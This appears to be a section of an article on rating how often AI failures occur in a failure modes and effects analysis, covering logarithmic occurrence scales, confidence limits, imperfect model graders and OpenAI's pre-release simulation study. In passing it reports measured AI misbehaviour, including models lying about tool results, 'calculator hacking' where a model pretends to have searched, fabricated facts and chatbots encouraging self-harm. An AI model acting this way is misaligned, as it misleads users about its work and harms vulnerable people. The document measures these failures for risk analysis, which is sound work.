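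For agents, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured the dependence between errors directly, in models that had to keep track of a changing state through a chain of reasoning steps. The chance of an error was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. For a given average error rate, this dependence makes a perfect run more likely, because more of the errors fall in runs that have already gone wrong. If only the previous step matters, the long-run average is about 3.3% errors per step. At that rate, twenty steps would all be correct 51% of the time if they were independent, and 53% of the time with the measured dependence.

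Larger departures also occur, as in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on workflows where later requests to a piece of software depend on earlier ones. The researchers measured how often an agent completed each part on its own, then multiplied these rates to predict its success on the whole workflow. The prediction was almost exact for two-part workflows (84.3% against an observed 84.4%) but too low for 20-part workflows (41.4% against 74.4%). Some of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final part and the earlier results that later parts needed, so an agent could make a mistake along the way and still pass.

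That is a fair description of much real work, where a mistake that the agent corrects may do no damage. "At least one error" and "the task failed" are therefore different events. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise models long-run reliability as depending mainly on how often an agent detects an error and recovers.

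Agents seem less likely to succeed after they have made an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for the coding agent SWE-agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain part of that difference, since they produce more failed edits. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated, from a reading of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks, that between 20% and 48% of them resembled a pattern in which earlier errors led to later ones. The researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective.

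A team that rates an agent should therefore run whole tasks and count the ones that fail. Calculating the task failure rate from the error rate of a single call could give a result that is too high, because the agent can recover from errors, or too low, because an early error can make later ones more likely.

### Rating per query or per day

Medical-device guidance does not prescribe a single unit. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists several possible scales for the probability of harm: per use, per device, per hour of use and within a population. Its sample scale has five levels, from "improbable" (below one in a million) to "frequent" (at least one in a thousand). If a model answers a million queries a day and *p* is one in a million, an error rates as "remote" per query but "frequent" per day.

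Rating per query keeps ratings comparable across deployments of different sizes. A pilot with 500 customers and a worldwide launch get the same rating if the customers ask the same kinds of question. The team can measure *p* before launch without guessing how many people will use the product, and a later change in the rating suggests a change in the model or the mix of questions rather than in the number of customers.

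A daily rating also stops distinguishing between failures when the volume is large. At a billion queries a day, the half-decade scale gives a 10 to any failure with a *p* above about 3 in 100 billion, so nearly every row would get a 10. A developer could reduce a failure's probability from one in a million to one in a billion without changing its rating.

A per-query rating, however, leaves out how many failures people experience. Standards Malaysia notes that there can be no harm without exposure, so the probability of harm should take the extent of exposure into account. Two chatbots with the same *p* get the same per-query rating even if one has a million times as many users. This matters most when a single failure would be catastrophic. If the *p* of a dangerous answer is 1 in 10 billion, a chatbot that handles a billion queries a day has a 63% chance of giving at least one within ten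 days.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate both quantities. They point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use leads to harm. Their method starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, and classifies the change:

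| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is too weak to determine a trend, the answer is "unclassifiable".

They applied this to conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that 2.4 million of 4 million conversations were harmful in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. This counts as "mitigating", although there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations. An occurrence rating would have shown only the improvement if it were made per exposure, and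 only the deterioration if it were made per year.

The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues took ChatGPT's rates of undesired responses from OpenAI's published tests and extended them to all chatbots. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because they were highly likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The direction of the trend is only slightly more certain. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of "mitigating" at 58.6% and of "escalating" at 9.8%, with the rest unclassifiable.

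In an FMEA, it seems best to rate occurrence per query (or per task, for an agent) and list the expected number of queries in the next column. Anyone can then calculate the expected number of failures, *np*, for a day or a year. For a failure that must never happen, the team should also calculate the chance of at least one occurrence over the product's life and base its decision on that.

### Which queries?

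OpenAI's warning about its tests applies to any measured *p*, because a model can be very reliable on most questions and unreliable on a few. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's queries fail with a probability of 1 in 100, and the other 98% with a probability of one in a million. The average is

*p* = 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. With a million queries, this is how the failures divide:

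| Group | Queries | *p* | Expected failures | Half-decade rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 | 1 |
| All | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 201 | 5 |

The overall rating of 5 is correct for the traffic as a whole, but it is three points too low for the risky queries and four too high for the rest. Here, 2% of the queries cause 99.5% of the failures, which fits Jones and colleagues' general point that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

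The average also depends heavily on the size of the risky group. If the group's share falls to 0.2%, the overall rating drops to 3, and if it grows to 20%, the rating rises to 7. A news story, a new group of customers or a change in the test set could move a chatbot between these ratings without any change to the model.

The orthodontic audit has a real mixture of this kind. Answers that could alter treatment made up 26.7% of responses to questions with a false premise and 1.8% of responses to the others. False premises appeared in 45% of the questions, presumably far more than in a dental practice. If they appeared in 2%, the same two rates would give an overall figure of 2.3% instead of 13.0%. This is only an illustration, because under Allaf and Ozcan's coding rules invented protocols could count only where the question had a false premise. They also say that their benchmark is a stress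 test and not a sample of ordinary use.

How risky questions are distributed among users also matters. If everyone asks 100 questions and each has the same 2% chance of being risky, about 2.0% of users will see at least one failure. If instead 2% of users ask only risky questions and the rest ask none, 1.3% of all users will see a failure, but 63% of that small group will. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. A company that looked only at the average user would miss the people it was failing repeatedly, who might be, for example, the only customers asking about bereavement fares.

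A team should split the row when it can recognise the risky queries in advance and they fall in a different band from the rest. Unusual refunds at the airline are a good candidate, since software could spot most of them and pass them to a member of staff. In the mixture above, passing the risky group to staff would prevent nearly all the failures while diverting 1 query in 50. A team also has reason to split a row when its failures differ in cause or severity. But each new row needs its own test data, so there is little point in dividing the traffic into groups too small to measure. No group will be perfectly uniform anyway, because rewording a query can change its risk.

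The team must also divide each group's failures by the number of queries in that group. If it divided by all traffic instead, it could split one failure mode into ten equal groups and lower every rating by two points without fixing anything. But dividing by the group's own queries makes rows harder to compare. A failure that affects 1 in 100 queries in a group with 2% of the traffic gets an 8, and one that affects 1 in 500 of all queries gets a 7, although the second failure happens ten times as often. Anyone comparing the two rows needs to see each group's share of traffic next to its rating.

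## How is a logarithmic occurrence scale built?

The published tables have uneven steps, and most give very rare failures the same rating. A team that has measured *p* per query can instead make its own table, with bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale. The team chooses the number of ratings and the highest and lowest probabilities worth distinguishing, then calculates most of the rest from those choices.

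### From two probabilities to ten bands

The highest of these probabilities, *U*, is the point above which the team would treat all failures alike. The airline would not launch a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 1 answer in 20, or in 1 in 2. The lowest probability, *L*, is the point below which a further improvement would change no decision, or no affordable test could detect it. The half-decade scale sets *U* at 10⁻¹·⁵ (about 1 in 32) and *L* at 10⁻⁵·⁵ (about 1 in 316,000).

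Everything above *U* gets a 10 and everything at or below *L* gets a 1, which leaves eight ratings for the range between them. The range is four decades, so each of the eight bands is half a decade wide. For a scale with *K* ratings, the width of a band in decades is:

*w* = (log10 *U* − log10 *L*) ÷ (*K* − 2)

Starting at *U* and repeatedly dividing by 3.16 gives the edges 1 in 32, 1 in 100, 1 in 316, 1 in 1,000 and so on down to 1 in 316,000. Every second edge is a power of ten, so the table is fairly easy to remember.

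A formula can replace the table. The band just below *U* has the rating *K* − 1, and the rating falls by one for every *w* decades below that. This expression therefore equals 9 at the first edge of the half-decade scale, 8 at the second, and so on:

*K* − 1 + (log10 *p* − log10 *U*) ÷ *w*

Between two edges it is a fraction, and rounding up gives the rating of the band. With *K* = 10, *U* = 10⁻¹·⁵ and *w* = ½, it becomes 9 + 2(log10 *p* + 1.5), which simplifies to 12 + 2 log10 *p*. Hence:

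O = ⌈12 + 2 log10 *p*⌉, limited to the range 1 to 10

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". For the airline's 1 in 2,000, log10 *p* is about −3.3, so the expression comes to 5.4 and the rating is 6. This is the full table:

| Rating | *p* is above | and no higher than | Expected failures in a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹·⁵ (1 in 32) | 1 | More than 31,600 |
| 9 | 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 10⁻¹·⁵ (1 in 32) | 10,000 to 31,600 |
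| 8 | 10⁻²·⁵ (1 in 316) | 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 3,160 to 10,000 |
| 7 | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 10⁻²·⁵ (1 in 316) | 1,000 to 3,160 |
| 6 | 10⁻³·⁵ (1 in 3,160) | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 316 to 1,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 10⁻³·⁵ (1 in 3,160) | 100 to 316 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ (1 in 31,600) | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 32 to 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 10⁻⁴·⁵ (1 in 31,600) | 10 to 32 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵·⁵ (1 in 316,000) | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 3.2 to 10 |
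| 1 | No lower limit | 10⁻⁵·⁵ (1 in 316,000) | 3.2 or fewer |

Between the two ends, a tenfold reduction in *p* always lowers the rating by two points. But rating 10 covers one and a half decades, so a model whose error rate falls from 90% to 4% is still rated 10, and rating 1 has no lower limit.

### Which rating an edge belongs to

A probability of exactly 1 in 100 lies on the boundary between ratings 8 and 9. The half-decade formula assigns every boundary value to the lower rating, so 1 in 100 is rated 8. The rounding rule for the automotive tables does the same.

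Safety standards tend to take the more cautious option of assigning a probability on the boundary between two levels to the more frequent one. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, and the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance on ISO 14971 both do this. A team that prefers this rule can use O = ⌊13 + 2 log10 *p*⌋, where the brackets mean "round down". The two formulas give different ratings only at the boundaries.

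The worst choice is to have no rule for a probability that falls exactly on the boundary between two levels. McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* reproduces the levels from the military standard's 1993 edition. That edition used "greater than" at both ends of each level, so a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 belonged to no level.

Raw measurements rarely fall exactly on the edge between two ratings, but rounded figures often do. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is exactly 1 in 10,000, which the first formula rates 4 and the second rates 5. Neither rating is certain, because if OpenAI rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, on either side of the edge.

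Software can cause two smaller problems. A program that calculates a base-10 logarithm by dividing one natural logarithm by another can return −2.9999999999999996 for 0.001 instead of −3, and the formula then rounds up to 7 instead of 6. Comparing *p* with the printed edges avoids this. The second problem is that zero has no logarithm, so a team that found no failures and enters *p* = 0 will get an error message. It should instead enter the highest rate that its test can't rule out. For 10,000 answers without a failure, that rate is about 3 in 10,000, which has a rating of 5.

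### Wider bands, or a longer scale

With ten ratings, the width of a band is one eighth of the range, so a scale that covers twice as many decades has bands twice as wide. A team that accepts bands of a full decade can use them in either of two ways. Seven ratings are enough to run from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million:

O = ⌈7 + log10 *p*⌉, limited to the range 1 to 7

Ten ratings reach from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion:

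O = ⌈10 + log10 *p*⌉, limited to the range 1 to 10

These two scales have the same band edges down to one in a million. For failures more frequent than that, the second scale's rating is always three higher than the first's. The scales differ in substance only for rarer failures, which the seven-rating scale groups in its lowest band.

Here are the measured rates from the earlier tables on all three scales, with the harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimated:

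| Failure | Rate | Half-decade | Seven ratings | Ten ratings to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, false birthday | 3 in 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | 74.0% | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Olmo-3-7B, the same | About 18% | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answer when asked once | 1.6% | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, any one of the remaining requests | 0 in 10,000 | At most 5 | At most 4 | At most 7 |
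| Five models, orthodontic answer that could alter treatment | 13.0% | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Harmful conversations, 2024 | 60% | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Harmful conversations, 2025 | 33% | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Six of the eight rates get the top rating on every scale. The estimated rate of harmful conversations fell by almost half in a year, but its rating did not change on any scale. Most of these rates come from deliberately hard tests, and rates from ordinary traffic would be more spread out. A team whose failures really are this common needs a different *U*. Raising *U* to 1 in 10 while keeping half-decade bands gives O = ⌈11 + 2 log10 *p*⌉, which separates 5% from 50%. But every failure at or below 1 in 100,000 would then get a 1.

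The orthodontic test also shows how an edge can turn a small difference in error rate into a one-point difference in rating. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 10 answers in 100 that could alter treatment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 11. On either decade scale, Claude is exactly on an edge and gets a rating one point lower than Gemini, although Allaf and Ozcan found no significant difference between any two models. The half-decade scale gives both a 10, but only by luck, since it would rate models at 3.1% and 3.2% one point apart.

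At the rare end, the choice of scale matters much more:

| Scale | *p* that gets a 1 | Most failures a day with a rating of 1, at a billion queries | Failure-free answers needed to support a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-decade | 1 in 316,000 or rarer | 3,160 | About 950,000 |
| Seven ratings | 1 in a million or rarer | 1,000 | About 3 million |
| Ten ratings to 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion or rarer | 1 | About 3 billion |

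The last column is for 95% confidence and assumes independent answers drawn from the right population. If a developer cuts the chance of a dangerous answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, the rating falls from 2 to 1 on the half-decade and seven-rating scales. On the longest scale it falls from 5 to 2, which better reflects a thousandfold improvement. But a developer is unlikely to support that 2 by plain sampling, because it would take about 300 million answers without a failure.

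The number of levels on the scale should therefore depend on the data. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, a manufacturer should use at least three levels and can use more when it is more confident in its estimates. The Bureau warns that using more than five can require significantly more data to tell the levels apart. When an estimate is in doubt, the Bureau suggests giving a broad range or showing that the probability is no higher than some value.

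A team has to know *p* to within a factor of ten to place a failure on the decade scales, and to within a factor of about three for the half-decade scale. An airline that has tested thousands of answers to refund questions can often estimate *p* that precisely for failures in the upper half of the table. If it has only a few hundred answers per row, the seven-rating scale is easier to defend. The longest scale seems useful only for failures so serious that the developer has a better way than plain sampling to estimate very small probabilities.

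### Precedents in safety engineering

Probability levels that go up in powers of ten are common outside the car industry. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of university slides, observe that broad classes are often more suitable than an exact failure rate, and they draw their five example classes on a logarithmic axis. Their classes, the military levels and the medical-device levels use nearly the same words:

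| Level | *MIL-STD-882E* | ISO 14971 guidance | Haugen and Rausand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more often | 1 in 1,000 or more often | Once a month or more often |
| Probable | Below 1 in 10, down to 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000, down to 1 in 10,000 | Once a year |
| Occasional | Below 1 in 100, down to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000, down to 1 in 100,000 | Once in 10 years |
| Remote | Below 1 in 1,000, down to 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 100,000, down to 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 100 years |
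| Improbable ("very unlikely" in the last column) | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000 years or less often |
| What the rate counts | Mishaps during a stated exposure | Harm, per use, device or hour of use, or within a population | Failures per year |

A rate of 1 in 2,000 is "remote" in the first column and "probable" in the second. A team that writes only the word on its worksheet therefore leaves the rate unclear, just as it would by writing a 4 without naming the table.

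The medical-device scale is the closest precedent for a scale with equal bands, because its three middle levels are each one decade wide. The military scale has two levels that are each one decade wide, followed by a "remote" level that covers three decades. McAllister and Turner explain that a committee set the numbers and did not have enough levels to give each one a single decade, so it jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it seemed unattainable. The jump is in the part of the range where a developer would most want detail.

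*MIL-STD-882E* is more useful on units. It defines frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps during a specified exposure. The exposure can be the life of one item, a number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service, and queries would fit into this list. But a mishap is an event that causes injury, damage or loss, so a team would have to multiply its *p* for errors by P2 before comparing it with the military levels.

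The standard also has a sixth level, "eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard into it. The half-decade scale has no such level, so its 1 covers both an impossible failure and one that happens 3 times in a million queries. A team can copy the military practice by marking impossible failures "eliminated" and keeping 1 for rare ones. An instruction in the chatbot's prompt never to invent policies would not justify marking that failure "eliminated".

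The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for FMEA no longer includes a table relating occurrence to frequency and probability. The 2006 edition, *Analysis techniques for system reliability*, had one, and also included methods from the car industry. The third edition, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers scale definition and the assessment of likelihood in an informative annex, which sets no requirements, and states that any industry or organisation can adapt FMEA to its needs. A team can therefore build its own scale and still follow the standard.

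### The cost of leaving the company's table

The main objection to a custom scale is that its ratings can't be compared with those in an organisation's existing FMEAs. Suppose the airline has used the per-thousand table for years and works on every row with an RPN above 200. The chatbot's row is rated 6 for severity and 8 for detection. An occurrence rating of 3 from the old table gives an RPN of 144, while a rating of 6 from the half-decade scale gives 288. The row crosses the threshold although the chatbot hasn't changed, and a manager who compares it with an old row for the baggage system will be misled.

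Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a programme must use the level definitions in the standard unless it gets formal approval for alternatives derived from them. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance on medical devices is more flexible and lets a manufacturer use different ranges for X-ray equipment and sterile dressings. The military standard requires a record of every numerical definition of probability, and the medical guidance requires the chosen levels to be recorded in the device's risk management file.

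Good records answer most of the objection. If the airline publishes its table and writes *p* and its unit beside each rating ("6; 1 in 2,000 refund questions"), anyone can look up the same failure in another table. It can also recompute the old rows. Where an old row has only a rating, the band still limits what the new one can be:

| Per-thousand rating | Range of *p*, with rounding up | Half-decade rating |
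|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 1 in 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 in 20 to just above 1 in 50 | 9 or 10 |
| 8 | 1 in 50 to just above 1 in 100 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to just above 1 in 200 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 in 200 to just above 1 in 500 | 7 or 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 500 to just above 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 to just above 1 in 2,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000 to just above 1 in 10,000 | 5 or 6 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to just above 1 in 100,000 | 3 or 4 |
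| 1 | 1 in 100,000 or rarer | 1 or 2 |

Half of the old ratings convert to a single new rating, and each of the others could convert to either of two. No rating goes down, so more rows would reach a threshold of 200 than before, and the airline would have to reset the threshold too. Rows that follow the 2019 handbook's main tables are harder to convert, because a rating for "detail changes to a proven design" contains no probability, so someone has to estimate one.

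The comparison defended in the objection is also weaker than it looks. The per-thousand table gives both the steering pump and the chatbot a 3, but the pump's rate is per pump and the chatbot's is per answer, so the matching ratings would not help a manager decide which failure to address first.

The objection is strongest when the team can't change the table, as when a car company requires its suppliers to use a particular one. A supplier can then enter the required rating in the O column and put *p* and the half-decade rating in the next two columns.

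## How sure can one be that a failure mode belongs in its band?

Suppose the airline got its figure of 1 in 2,000 by finding 5 invented policies in 10,000 answers. Even if the true rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, about a quarter of tests this size would find 3 or fewer, and the team would then rate the chatbot 5 or lower on the half-decade scale instead of 6.

### What a count can support

The simplest case is a test with no failures. As before, *n* independent answers all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a large *p* would make such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

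(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text and finds that it takes 2,995 clean documents to bound the rate below 1 in 1,000; the rule of three gives 3,000.

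| Answers without a failure | 95% upper limit on *p* | Half-decade ratings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 1 to 9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 1 to 7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,340 | 1 to 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,400 | 1 to 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 334,000 | 1 |

Certifying a rating of 1 takes about 950,000 answers without a failure, as calculated earlier, or about 1.5 million if the team allows one failure. A model that deserves a 1 can still fail the first test. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has only a 39% chance of giving 950,000 answers without a failure.

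When a test does find failures, the true rate could be lower or higher than the measured one, so the usual 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Its lower limit is the *p* at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the *p* at which a count this low or lower would. These are the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, limits, and a spreadsheet can calculate them from the beta distribution. For *k* failures in *n* answers, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also uses this form for the lower limit.

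| Result | Rating of the measured rate | 95% limits on *p* | Ratings within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 3 | 1 in 413,000 to 1 in 13,800 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 6 | 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 860 | 5 to 7 |
| 50 in 100,000 | 6 | 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 1,500 | 6 |

(For clean runs, the earlier table puts the whole 5% on the upper side. A team that kept to 2.5% would get a limit of about 3.7/*n*, and 0 failures in 10,000 would then allow a 6.)

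How sure one can be of the band depends more on the number of failures than on the number of answers. The interval becomes narrower than a half-decade band only at about 14 failures, and even then it may cross the edge of a band. Finding 14 failures takes about 28,000 answers if the failure rate is 1 in 2,000, but 1.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

These limits assume independent answers to queries drawn at random from the right population. In an earlier example, 1 in 100 of the chatbot's questions concerned an unusual refund, and the chatbot invented a policy for 5% of those. If the team asks 10,000 different questions, it has less than a 1% chance of seeing no failures. If it asks 100 questions 100 times each, it still gets 10,000 answers, but there is a 37% chance that none of the questions concerns an unusual refund. The test would then show no failures, and the rule of three would give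 an upper limit below the true rate.

The team must also fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose it tests 10,000 answers, finds a failure, makes a prompt change that has no effect, and repeats this until a run has no failures. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing any single run, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 runs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that a test whose length depends on its results needs a sequential procedure.

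### When the grader makes mistakes

Very few teams can have people read 950,000 answers, so the grader is usually another language model. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1 good answer in 2,000. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 1 real failure and about 50 good answers. The measured rate of 51 in 100,000 gets a 6 on the half-decade scale, while the true rate gets a 2.

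The grader's false-alarm rate sets a minimum for the measured failure rate. Even a chatbot that never failed would have 50 flags in 100,000 and a rating of 6, so improving the chatbot would not help. A longer test would not help either, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often the grader flags answers, not how often the chatbot fails.

Grading errors can put a failure mode in the wrong band. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes automated graders at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The graders had flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model that re-examined the flags did not corroborate 94% of them. On a test set of 2,482 difficult cases, 21 graders raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures. The flags make up 7.7% of all the graders' verdicts, which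 corresponds to a rating of 10, while the confirmed failures make up about 0.05%, a rating of 6. In another incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind one grader, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse.

There is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the grader catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of good responses, then:

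flagged rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (flagged rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.00051 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.00001, the true rate. The team has to estimate *s* and *f* from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. They also find that the correction stays unbiased when the share of failures differs between the labelled responses and the test, whereas some newer methods become biased.

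For rare failures, however, the correction subtracts one small number from another that is almost equal. If the team estimates *f* at 52 in 100,000 instead of 50, the corrected failure rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. Three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because there were only three labelled examples of one kind. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction is unstable whenever *s* − *f* is small, as it is for a poor grader.

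In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled responses narrow the interval to a width of 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to estimate a chatbot's overall accuracy, but an interval from 0 to 10% covers every rating on the half-decade scale. By their variance formula, estimating a *p* of 1 in 100,000 to within plus or minus 1 in 100,000 would take about 19 million labelled good responses with the grader in the example.

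Having people check the flags takes far less effort. In the example, they would read 51 responses for every 100,000 graded and discard 50. Rohlfs and colleagues also made their graders stricter about what counts as a failure, and for many graders they required several runs to agree. These changes raised the share of flags that were real from 0.6% to 49%.

Checking flagged responses does not reveal the failures that the grader misses. Rohlfs and colleagues tested for misses with 570 invented responses that contained blatant failures, and the revised graders caught all of them. But one grader was tested on only 12 of these, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Subtler failures are presumably harder to catch. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, model graders recognised only about a fifth of the known failure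 patterns. If a grader catches one failure in five, the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 3/*n* to 15/*n*, and a run of 10,000 answers without a flag is compatible with ratings of 1 to 7 instead of 1 to 5.

A team may not need an exact rate if it only has to defend a rating. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold when the grader is imperfect. For an FMEA, the natural threshold is the band's upper limit.

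### Forecasting the rate before release

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong rate if the mix of queries in the test differs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI addresses this problem. It takes a random sample of real conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response. A grader then counts the failures. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic and compares the results.

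The study used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying information removed, from four releases of ChatGPT's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these came from GPT-5.4. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving disallowed content such as harassment and 9 involving conduct such as lying about a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers registered them before seeing the outcomes, whereas the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

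Across the 60 pairs of forecast and outcome for these three models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses, with half-decade ratings in brackets:

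| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Outcome | Rate for the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 (5) | 15.9 (5) | 25.0 (5) |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 (7) | 206.8 (7) | 65.0 (6) |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 (6) | 110.2 (7) | 88.7 (6) |
| Extremism | 1.3 (3) | 4.6 (4) | 0.9 (2) |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 (7) | 322.3 (8) | 267.7 (7) |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 (3) | 35.2 (6) | 11.0 (5) |

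The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast, a difference of three points on the half-decade scale. On the one-in-N table, the forecast gets a 3 and the outcome a 4, only one point apart, because the bands are wider.

For the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast gives the correct half-decade rating in 9 cases, is one point off in 10, and is three points off for calculator hacking. This is a good result for a forecast, but reusing the previous model's rates would also have given 9 correct ratings, with none more than two points off. Williams and colleagues' statistical comparison also found no overall advantage over the previous rates. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because much of it may come from some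 kinds of misbehaviour always being more common than others.

The simulation is more useful when rates change. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, its forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in 8. For changes of that size across all the releases, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content. On that subset, they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

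To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself, such as tools that behaved differently. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which could move a rating on a half-decade scale by at most one point.

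The same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so if they consistently made the same false alarm, both rates would be too high but would still agree. The conversations also exclude business customers, software that calls the model directly, and chats with attached files. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000, which corresponds to an occurrence rating of 2.

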